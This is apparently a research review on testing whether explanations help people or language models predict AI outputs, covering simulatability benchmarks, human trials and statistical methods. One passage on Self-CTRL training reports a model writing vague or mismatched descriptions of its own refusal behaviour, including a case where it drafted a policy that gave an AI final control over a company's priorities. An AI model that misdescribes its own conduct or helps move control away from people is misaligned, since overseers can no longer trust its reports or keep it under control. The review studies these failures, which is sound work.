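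The matching order is weak evidence by itself. Three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

The researchers also ran two new tests with 20 people in each condition. In one, participants judged whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. They were right 69.4% of the time with LIME (95% interval ±12.4 points) and 48.6% without an explanation (±5.6). A program trained on 16 examples scored 94.5% with LIME and 55.6% without. The program's scores correctly indicated that LIME would help people, but its gain was almost twice as large as theirs. People's accuracy with LIME also varied widely because many learned how to use it and others didn't, and a single accuracy figure from a program doesn't show this variation.

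However, people who saw explanations from SHAP, the feature attribution method that Novoa-Paradela and colleagues used, scored 41.4% (±6.1), about 7 points below people who saw none, although that difference could be chance. SHAP gives a feature a positive score if it raised the output, and people can easily misread this as meaning that increasing the feature would raise the output further. Feedback during training can teach a program not to make this mistake, but people had only 15 practice questions and may get no feedback at all outside an experiment. Testing explanations on a trained program may therefore not reveal that they mislead people.

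In the other test, participants judged whether a model's training data contained a particular fault. SHAP was again one of the explanations tested, and this time it helped both the program and people. The paper warns that a program's accuracy does not indicate how accurate people will be, and that small differences between explanations may not carry over to people.

### Testing GPT-4 on questions without right answers

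Mills and colleagues designed their 2023 test, ALMANACS, so that GPT-4 couldn't predict the target model's outputs just by answering the questions correctly. A calculus textbook would help someone predict the answers of a model that is good at calculus, even though the book contains nothing about the model. They therefore used questions with no objectively right answer, on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions.

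The questions came from templates with five blanks. GPT-4 saw the target model's answers to the ten most similar example questions, with or without explanations, and predicted its answer to a new question. Some test questions contained phrases that never appeared in the examples, so copying the answer to a similar question would not always work.

The four explanation methods did little to help GPT-4 predict the two target models' outputs. For one target model, the average divergence between GPT-4's probabilities and the model's (0 is a perfect match) was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them.

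Mills and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all by building an artificial target model that gave each of the five blanks a weight and added up the results. GPT-4's divergence was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a rough description of how the blanks affected the answer, and 0.16 with the exact weights. GPT-4 can therefore use a good explanation when its predictions are poor without one. The check doesn't show whether a moderately useful explanation could have helped in the main test, where GPT-4 already predicted much better.

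The ten human labellers answered questions on five of the topics and saw the same examples as GPT-4. Overall, no explanation method clearly improved either GPT-4's predictions or people's. On hiring decisions, however, written reasons and lists of important words helped people but not GPT-4. This looks like a ceiling effect, because in the main results for the same target model, GPT-4's divergence on hiring decisions was already 0.02 without an explanation.

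GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every task. Mills and colleagues suggest that their automated test is therefore more likely to miss an explanation that would help people than to favour one that would not.

### Ranking explanations based on concepts

ConSim tests concept-based explanations, in which a concept is a pattern in a neural network's internal activity. Each explanation describes its concepts by the words that activate them most, and shows how strongly each concept counts for or against an output. For one concept in a model that identifies people's professions from short biographies, the words might be "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth".

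In the most detailed version of the test, the predictor went through three phases:

1. It read a description of the task and a list of the concepts that mattered most for each class.
2. It saw 20 inputs with the target model's outputs and the concepts that contributed to each one.
3. It predicted the outputs for 20 new inputs, without explanations.

Other versions left out the examples, the explanations or both. The target model had classified half of the inputs correctly and half incorrectly.

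Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, as the main predictor. They ranked the methods by treating each version of the experiment as a vote, in which one method beat another if it led to more accurate predictions. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the network's activity as a sum of positive parts, came first.

Counting votes lets researchers combine results from datasets of different difficulty. But a method that usually wins by half a point gets the same rank as one that usually wins by ten, so a high rank doesn't mean a method is much better than the others, or even very useful. Poché and colleagues say that language models don't replace studies with people, and present their results as an approximation that could justify running them.

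### A larger test with small gains

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché and a partly different team repeated the ConSim experiment with different target models and a different predictor. The ranking was broadly the same. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity using many patterns, only a few of them active at once, came first. Two older statistical methods again came near the bottom.

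The team then extended the test to two other types of explanation, LIME feature attributions and written justifications. A separate language model wrote the justifications because the target models were classifiers. The tests covered film reviews, news articles, emotions and professions, and the predictors were four language models with up to 15 billion parameters.

The table shows the results when the predictors could see the class names. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the matching test without explanations. The researchers tested concepts in three versions, with and without examples.

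| Predictor | Concepts | Feature attributions | Written justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better in all three versions | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better in two of three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | Better in all three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse in two of three | Worse | Worse |

For the first three predictors, concepts generally added only 1 to 3 points. These gains were small compared with their variation between datasets and samples. Each average came from 100 paired comparisons, so a small gain can be statistically significant even if explanations often make predictions less accurate.

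The first three predictors averaged about 64% to 68% across the different versions. They had more than 30 points of room to improve, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the small gains.

Llama-3.1-8B was the least capable of the four, and the paper suggests that its results might be dismissed as a failure of the predictor. That may be right, but leaving out a predictor after seeing its results makes the results look more consistent than they are. Researchers should decide in advance how capable a predictor has to be, for example by requiring a minimum score on a check like the one Mills and colleagues ran with an artificial target model.

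### Scoring 70% without seeing any examples

As noted earlier, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets when they saw only the task description and class names. Since the target model was right on half of the test inputs, the score is:

score = ½ × share matched where the target is right + ½ × share matched where it is wrong

To reach 70%, even a predictor that matches every output where the target model is right must also match some of the target model's errors:

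70% = ½ × 100% + ½ × share of errors matched

share of errors matched = 40%

This is a minimum. If the predictor matches only 90% of the outputs where the target model is right, it must match 50% of the errors to reach 70% overall.

The predictors can't have learned these errors from the target model, because they hadn't seen any of its outputs. They must have made many of the same mistakes, or given reasonable answers that the answer key counted as wrong. Both explanations are plausible when the classes are anger, annoyance and neutral.

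The paper calls direct task-solving a shortcut. According to its hypothesis, predictors rely mainly on what they already know about the task, and explanations change their predictions only slightly. Several other results fit this:

- On the film reviews mentioned earlier, where predictors nearly always gave the correct label, they matched the target model only 45% to 53% of the time.
- One concept method's explanation for the class "dentist" listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence in favour. Another listed only academic words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against. Yet predictors averaged 71.2% with both methods when choosing between dentists, physicians and surgeons.
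- Telling the predictor to reproduce another classifier's outputs, even when it disagreed with them, generally lowered its score.

The gains were clearest on the easily confused emotion labels discussed earlier. This also fits the hypothesis, because predictors had lower baselines there and so had more to learn from the explanations. The result supports using harder tasks, but it comes from only one dataset, which could differ from the others in ways besides difficulty.

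The paper notes that its results do not show that the explanations went unused. On average, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction in 77% to 90% of cases, so they differed in 10% to 23%. Suppose an explanation changes ten of a predictor's 100 yes/no predictions, correcting six and spoiling four. Accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points, even though ten predictions changed. Some changes may come from the wording or length of the prompt. Replacing the explanation with a placebo of similar length would help to show how many.

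### Hiding the class names

ConSim had already tried to prevent the shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A predictor that recognises a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label means "surgeon", and without examples or explanations it can only guess.

The 2026 paper shows that this creates another problem. Its researchers devised a deliberately empty explanation that listed each class's name as the only concept for that class. When the class names were visible, the explanation added no information, and the predictor's average score was within 0.2 points of its score without explanations. When the names were hidden, the same explanation revealed, for example, that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It then raised the average score by 13.8 points and outperformed every real method, including sparse autoencoders, which it beat by 2.2 points.

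Sparse autoencoders must therefore have gained about 11.6 points over no explanation when the names were hidden:

13.8 − 2.2 = 11.6 percentage points

Much of that gain could come from revealing the class names. Words like "D.D.S." and "teeth" make it obvious which class is "dentist" even if they give no information about the target model's mistakes. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't solve this, because synonyms and related words can reveal them too. An explanation can therefore score well on the automated test while being useless to anyone who already knows the class names.

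### Making automated tests more reliable

The paper also recommends testing an explanation that reveals only the class names, to see how much of the score could come from leakage. If a real method doesn't score higher than this explanation when the names are hidden, the test gives no evidence that the method explains anything beyond the names.

It also recommends that researchers use several language models as predictors, favour the more capable ones and report each one's results separately. They should repeat the test with enough different samples to get stable estimates, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.

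More capable predictors may have less to gain from explanations, which is partly why the stronger of Hong and Roth's two language-model judges gained less than the weaker one. The best predictor for a test is therefore one that can follow explanations but can't already predict most of the outputs without them.

The paper's conclusions may not apply to larger language models. None of its predictors had more than 15 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering. A model that reasons might make better use of an explanation, or it might get better at the original task.

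### When a program can stand in for people

To find out whether a program can replace people in a particular kind of test, researchers should give both the same items and compare four things:

- **Rankings.** The program and people should find the same explanations most useful. Comparing only two or three explanations is a weak check because their order can easily match by chance.
- **Baselines.** If the program predicts much better than people without an explanation, it may have too little headroom to show a benefit that people would get.
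- **Errors.** The program and people should find the same items difficult. Two predictors that are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of yes/no items even if their errors are unrelated, so the agreement of roughly 60% between people and a language-model judge in Hong and Roth's study is little evidence of similar errors.
- **Gains.** The explanation should improve predictions by similar amounts and on the same items. A program that gains 10 points on easy items is a poor substitute for people who gain 10 points on hard ones.

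A program can pass one of these checks and fail another. In the SimEvals comparison on income records, the program's ranking and raw gains matched people's, but the baselines were at least 11 points apart. In ALMANACS, no method clearly helped either GPT-4 or people overall, but their results differed on hiring decisions.

How closely a language model's results need to match people's depends on how researchers will use them. If they only want to choose three methods out of 50 for a human trial, roughly similar rankings are enough. To claim that an explanation will help people by 5 points, they need evidence that the model's gains match people's for that type of task and explanation. Poché and colleagues cite work by De Bona and colleagues (2024), who found that language models' results tend to correlate with people's. A correlation supports using a model to choose between methods but doesn't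 show that the gains are the same size.

Researchers who use a language model to screen explanations should also test some of its low-ranked ones on people. Otherwise they won't find out whether the model rejected something useful. For example, a trial could compare people given explanations from the model's two top-ranked methods, people given explanations from a method it ranked near the bottom, and people given none. If the low-ranked method improves people's predictions as much as the other two do, the model isn't a reliable way to screen these explanations.

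### Training explanations to help a predictor

Automating the predictions also makes it possible to train a model to write explanations that improve them. Pres and colleagues did this in June 2026 with Self-CTRL, the training method mentioned earlier. They ask a language model to describe how it behaves in a certain type of situation, and separately record what it does in such a situation. An automated system scores how well the two match, and reinforcement learning makes well-matched pairs more likely. The training can change the description, the behaviour or both.

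The first test of Self-CTRL used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. The researchers trained a model to generate flips for every coin but told it the exact probabilities for only half of them. The model learned to imitate the other coins but couldn't state their probabilities correctly. Self-CTRL then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. On ten coins left out of this training, the match between its stated probabilities and its flips improved from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Explanations like these should help people as well as programs, since anyone can use a probability of 70% to predict the next flip.

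The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, wrote two or three sentences about which requests it would refuse in a category such as hate speech. Without safeguards, the descriptions often became vague statements, such as a promise to "be safe", that fitted almost anything. Pres and colleagues therefore had several language-model judges with conflicting ethical outlooks score each pair, because such judges would probably disagree about what a vague rule required.

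Gemini-2.5-Flash, a language model from Google, tested the descriptions by writing 400 borderline requests and predicting whether the Llama model would refuse them. Before training, Llama's descriptions made these predictions slightly worse, with a normalised gain of −9%. When Self-CTRL changed only the descriptions, the gain rose to 81%. Training only the behaviour made Llama safer, but the descriptions then made predictions worse, with a gain of −29%.

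In another test, Gemini read a description and wrote one request that the model should refuse and one that it should accept. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, and after training it refused 92%. This result is weaker evidence because it has no baseline without descriptions, and Gemini wrote different requests after reading different descriptions. Some of the trained descriptions mentioned only extreme requests, such as instructions for suicide. If Gemini wrote similarly extreme requests, most people could have predicted the refusals without reading a description.

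The borderline requests avoid this problem because they were the same in every condition. But the improvement might come from knowing a simple fact about the model rather than knowing its rules in detail. If the model accepted most of the 400 requests, the sentence "this model rarely refuses" might have helped Gemini nearly as much as the trained descriptions. Researchers could test this by giving some predictors only that sentence.

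It is unclear whether people would benefit as much as Gemini did. Short written rules are easy to remember, and the descriptions helped Gemini even though they were trained with other judges. But some of them would probably confuse people. In one case, a user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant final control over which projects to prioritise, and the model wrote it. The trained description for requests about human control over AI was that the model would not explain how to hack credit card systems or commit suicide. A predictor that takes this list literally can conclude that the model will accept anything not on it, but a person might reasonably assume that a model with such rules would also refuse to hand control of a company's decisions to an AI.

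A human trial could settle this fairly easily. Training only the descriptions is meant to leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged, so researchers could use the same requests and outputs for every group. One group would see the original descriptions, another the trained ones, a third the single sentence about how often the model refuses, and a fourth nothing. If the trained descriptions improved Gemini's predictions but not people's, the training would have produced explanations that only suit language models. Researchers could then include people's predictions in the training, or at least use them to decide which version of the model to keep.

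## Interpreting a gain or its absence

Human trials often find gains close to zero. This may be because the explanation contained nothing useful, but it can also result from the questions, the number of participants or how people used the explanation.

### Finding the cause of a null result

When a trial finds no clear gain, researchers should first check the scores they already have. If the baseline was within a point or two of the highest attainable accuracy, the trial provides almost no evidence about the explanation. If accuracy on balanced yes/no items stayed near 50% even with the explanation, there may have been a floor effect. If the scores are well away from both limits, researchers should check whether the interval around the estimated gain includes gains large enough to be useful.

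The remaining checks need data that researchers must plan to collect. In one check, they give an extra group a perfect explanation, such as the exact rule of a simple artificial target model, as Mills and colleagues did with GPT-4 as the predictor. If this group doesn't improve either, the test probably can't detect the benefit of any explanation. If it gains 25 points and the group with the ordinary explanation gains none, the problem is probably the ordinary explanation. The artificial model should be about as complicated as the real one, because a simpler model would make it too easy for the perfect explanation to help.

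Researchers should check whether people read the explanation, using reading times, comprehension questions or signs that it influenced what people did. If most people ignored it, the trial still shows the effect of offering such an explanation to people like these, but not whether reading it could help. Leaving out the people who ignored it would probably bias the comparison with the group that had no explanation, because careful readers are likely to be better predictors anyway.

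### Ruling out a useful gain

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a gain of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out any gain or loss large enough to matter. Researchers first choose the smallest change that would matter, called the margin. If the margin is 5 points, they run one test against a gain of 5 points or more and another against a loss of 5 points or more. If both p-values are below .05, they can conclude that the true effect is between −5 and +5 points. Checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside that range is equivalent to running both tests.

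A non-inferiority test is one-sided. It tests whether people given a shorter explanation, or none, could predict worse than people given a fuller one by more than a set margin. If the margin is 5 points and the top of the 90% interval for the gain is below that, people without the explanation predict nearly as well as people with it.

The table shows three possible trials with a margin of 5 points.

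| Trial | Gain | 90% interval | Zero ruled out? | Gain of 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 to 3 | No | Yes |
| B | +1 | −7 to 9 | No | No |
| C | +3 | 1.5 to 4.5 | Yes | Yes |

Trials A and B would both show no significant gain, but only A gives good evidence that the explanation makes little difference. In trial C, the explanation helps, but by less than the researchers decided would matter.

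Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, and base it on how people will use the explanation. An explanation that doubles the time people spend on each case needs a larger gain to be worthwhile than one they can read at a glance. Small margins also require many participants. If the true gain is zero and individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, a before-and-after trial with an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test needs:

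n = ((1.645 + 1.28) × 15 ÷ 5)² ≈ 77 people for a margin of 5 points

n = ((1.645 + 1.28) × 15 ÷ 2)² ≈ 480 people for a margin of 2 points

### A null result that a ceiling can't explain

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people unusually good access to a target model in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* and still found no clear gain. Their two target models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 88% and 90% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. One was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word in the review, and the other was based on BERT, a neural network for processing text.

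The 173 participants, in seven groups of about 25, each spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They predicted the model's output for each review, then tried to edit the review to lower the model's confidence or change its output. They could watch both change as they typed. During training, all but the two control groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered most. A test review followed every two training reviews, so that people had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

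The last column of the table shows how often participants' edits reversed the model's output on test reviews, when no explanations were visible. The gains are adjusted for differences between sets of reviews, so they don't exactly match the differences in accuracy.

| Target model | Explanation | Prediction accuracy | Gain (95% interval) | Outputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | – | 15.0% |
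| Linear | The model's own word weights | 54.5% | +2.3 (−2.1 to 6.7) | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | – | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | −1.2 (−9.9 to 3.1) | 13.6% |
| BERT | Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | +3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) | 21.3% |
| BERT | The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6) | 31.6% |

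A ceiling can't explain these results, because the baselines left more than 40 points of headroom. Participants were much closer to chance. Someone who ignored the linear model and simply judged whether each review was fake would match its output about 58% of the time:

(0.88 × 0.60) + (0.12 × 0.40) ≈ 58%

Most groups scored slightly less than this, so they seem to have learned little that helped them predict.

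The intervals rule out large average gains but not all useful ones. For the linear model's weights, the 90% interval is about −1.4 to 6.0 points, so a gain of 5 points is still possible. For LIME it is about −4.6 to 4.5, which would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. But the accuracy figures cover all 30 predictions, including the first, which people made before seeing any explanation. If the benefit grew steadily from zero to 8 points during the session, the average would be only about 4 points, so even the LIME result doesn't rule out a useful gain by the end.

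Participants did pay attention to the highlights. They made over 40% of their edits to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, about twice the share expected from random editing.

The linear model also comes close to a test of a perfect explanation, since participants saw its actual weights. They still had to remember weights from earlier reviews and add them up for a new one. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could predict the outputs of a linear model with two features but not one with eight, and a hotel review contains many more than eight words.

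The editing results suggest that people learned something they couldn't use for prediction. Those who saw the list of cue words reversed BERT's output on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% in the control group, but they predicted its outputs no better. A person can reverse an output by remembering and inserting a few words that the model associates with genuine reviews, but predicting an output requires weighing those words against everything else in the review. The missing gain is therefore most likely due to a floor effect.

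The evidence from the linear model is weaker. Participants who saw its weights reduced its confidence in test reviews by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 in the control group. The paper describes the difference as significant, but its reported interval, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

### When feedback helped and explanations didn't

An earlier experiment shows that people can learn to predict a neural network even when explanations don't help them. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) used a model that answered questions about images. Each of 280 people saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 training images and then 50 test images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from 1,000 possible ones.

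Some participants found out after each training image whether their prediction was right. This feedback raised test accuracy from 62.7% to about 75.8% for people predicting whether the model would be correct, and from 21.3% to 51.1% for people predicting its exact answers. They learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" when asked whether it was raining, and that it was bad at counting people.

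The explanations were either heatmaps of the parts of the image and question that the model relied on, or a bar chart that showed its confidence in its top five answers but not the answers. None of them made a significant difference, whether or not people also had feedback. The large effect of feedback shows that the test could detect learning. Even after feedback, people predicting exact answers could still have improved by almost 49 points.

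A ceiling effect is harder to rule out for people predicting whether the model would be correct. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a program to make this prediction from the model's confidence in all 1,000 answers, and it was right 81% of the time. People's accuracy after feedback was therefore at least 5 points below what was achievable, though the full gap is unknown. A program given only the top five confidence values was right 61.4% of the time, little better than the 58.3% it would have scored by always predicting that the model would be correct. The bar charts therefore probably didn't contain enough information to add much to what people had learned from feedback.

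The conclusion that explanations made no difference rests partly on overlapping confidence intervals. This is a weak argument because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they also found that they easily imagined patterns in the explanations that weren't there, which may be another problem.

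Participants in Arora and colleagues' experiment on fake hotel reviews also saw the model's output after each prediction, but they did barely better than chance. A person who sees the same question 50 times can learn a few patterns that explain many of the answers, but the clues that separate fake reviews from genuine ones are subtler, and each review contains many of them.

### From predicting an AI system to making decisions with it

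An explanation that clearly improves people's predictions might still make no difference in practice. Most people use AI systems to get something done, and predicting the outputs is at most a part of that. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that prediction tests force people to pay attention to explanations. In ordinary work, people focus on their own decision and may hardly look at the explanation, especially if it takes effort to understand.

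One experiment used photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients. The system was right 75% of the time. It gave either example-based explanations, which showed four meals it classed as similar, or ingredient-based ones, which listed the main ingredients it had identified.

In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the system's judgement for 24 meals. In the second, 102 different people made their own judgements about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendations, and 18 had no help. People who saw explanations saw each type of explanation for half of the meals.

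| | Example-based | Ingredient-based |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the system: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Making decisions: accuracy when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making decisions: accuracy when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Making decisions: preferred by | 37% | 63% |

People preferred example-based explanations when predicting and ingredient-based ones when making decisions. Nothing in the prediction task suggested that example-based explanations would help people overrule the system's mistakes, either. When the explanations in that task were wrong, people predicted the output correctly 40% of the time with examples and 41% with ingredients.

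The experiment didn't measure a predictive gain, because nobody made predictions without an explanation, so these results don't show that such a gain is a poor guide to decisions. Participants also knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the system would be right, but they scored 64%. The two tasks did agree on overall accuracy, which didn't differ significantly between the two types of explanation in either task.

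Explanations appeared to improve decisions. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The p-value for the difference between 68% and 74% is .02. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test treats each person's 24 answers as independent and the group without explanations had only 19 people.

Buçinca and colleagues found some support for their argument about attention when they asked 11 other people to think aloud while making decisions. Eight of the 11 preferred the example-based explanations, as people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely, but 11 people are too few to be sure.

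Supporters of prediction tests can reply that accurate prediction is a minimum requirement. If people can't predict a system's outputs when they are concentrating on its explanations, they are unlikely to do so when they are busy with another task. A prediction test could then rule out bad explanations, though passing it wouldn't prove that an explanation helps in practice.

This is a good argument when people have to anticipate what the system will do, for example when deciding which cases to give it. It is weaker when they can check each recommendation as it arrives. In one of the meal tasks, the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example photographs made the mistake visible. A person could overrule that recommendation without being able to predict what the system would do with the next meal.

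### Whether explanations improve decisions

Early results with real users were discouraging. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a study in which fraud analysts at Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud, reviewed online purchases. The analysts made no better decisions with explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third method than with the model's score alone.

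Newer evidence suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of that answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81.

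The second experiment divided 100 people among five conditions. Every group that saw the AI system's answers did much better than people working alone, but explanations again had no clear added benefit. The system was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. People who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of these errors, while people who saw the probability the system gave each answer corrected 37.5%. The differences in error correction between conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055).

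In the third experiment, 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. This time, explanations made a large difference.

| | Answer only | Answer and the AI system's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Agreed with the AI system when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Corrected the AI system when it was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |

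People who read the explanations did better than the AI system, which was right on 60% of the questions. A reader can check a written argument about a logic question step by step, whereas a description of a visual pattern may be harder to compare with the picture. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each condition and ten questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They also report identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, and at least one set is probably a copying mistake. The experiment didn't test whether participants could predict the AI system's answers, and participants may have benefited from the explanations without learning to do so.

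Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a method for assessing beforehand whether explanations could improve a decision. They first estimate how much better a perfect reasoner could decide using the information in each case than someone who knows only how common each outcome is. They then estimate how much of that improvement people already achieve without explanations. The rest is the most that explanations could add. A program calculates each explanation from the input and the model's output, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing new from it. Explanations can help only because people don't make full use of that information.

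They applied this to two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, they achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. LIME highlights raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13). Highlights on randomly chosen words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so most of the benefit may have come from something other than the information in the explanations, such as closer reading. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people weren't already using, and their effects ranged from −2 to +1 points.

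A useful explanation can also go partly unused. In a third test, a language model stood in for a person judging whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. The three most important patterns in that other model's internal activity contained nearly all the information needed, but showing them to the judge raised its accuracy by only 2 points.

Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions on average. The results differ so much between logic questions and visual puzzles that this average is a poor guide to whether explanations will help in any particular use.

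### Ratings are no substitute for measured gains

People can feel that an explanation helped them when it didn't, so asking them is no substitute for testing their predictions, though it would be much easier. Hong and Roth's volunteers, for example, gained far more confidence than accuracy. Chen and Talwalkar describe a similar result from an experiment that simulated matching research papers to reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw none.

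Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", then compared the ratings with people's predictions in the counterfactual test. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points for income records. These results don't provide clear evidence of a link, but they don't rule one out. If each step on the scale added 5 points, which both ranges allow, the ratings would be quite informative.

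One possible reason for the weak link is that most studies ask about something other than prediction, such as trust or the quality of the explanation. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) therefore introduces a questionnaire about how predictable a system feels. People rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

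The researchers tried the measure on 200 people who predicted whether a system would classify short sentences as positive or negative. Scores on the measure had almost no correlation with the number of correct predictions (r = 0.05). The 95% interval is about −0.09 to 0.19, so a strong correlation is very unlikely.

The two measures also changed under different conditions. People felt the system was more predictable when it showed word importance as a heatmap instead of a bar chart, although both contained the same information and the format didn't significantly affect accuracy. When the researchers added random errors to the system's word scores, people made fewer correct predictions but didn't feel the system was less predictable.

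People's ratings of how predictable a system is may still contain some information about how accurately they can predict it. After adjusting for trust and other factors, Schuff and colleagues found that people with higher predictability scores made somewhat more correct predictions, while people who trusted the system more made fewer. People who found the system predictable also tended to trust it, so the two patterns may have cancelled out in the simple correlation. With only the questionnaire scores, a researcher would still have little idea how well people could predict the system.

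### Whether a predictive gain shows that an explanation is faithful

An explanation can improve predictions by describing what a model usually does without describing what causes that behavior. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, telling people "It nearly always answers no" would have helped them predict the model's answers to "Is it raining?" but would not have explained why the model gave those answers.

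An explanation can help people predict a model's outputs even if it is wrong about their cause. Suppose a loan model uses only income, but the explanation says it approves people from wealthy postcodes. If income and postcode point to the same decision for 90% of applicants, someone who believes the explanation will predict 90% of the outputs correctly, which could be a large gain over the baseline. The explanation would fail if the link between postcode and income weakened, for example because many people on low incomes moved into the wealthy areas.

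A counterfactual test can expose this mistake if it changes one feature at a time, but a forward test on ordinary applicants can't. The explanation implies that changing only the postcode from wealthy to poor will change the decision, which never happens. It also implies that changing only the income will leave the decision the same, but a large enough change in income alters it. A gain on questions like these is much better evidence of faithfulness than a gain on ordinary cases.

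A gain shows only that the explanation contained something useful about the model. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations from other models produced most of the same improvement. People can also predict well without understanding why. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some participants predicted well but named the wrong rule.

The absence of a gain doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. The word weights in Arora and colleagues' experiment came directly from the linear model, yet people who saw them predicted its outputs little better than people who didn't. A list of the ten most important words would describe the model less completely, but it might help people more because they could remember it.
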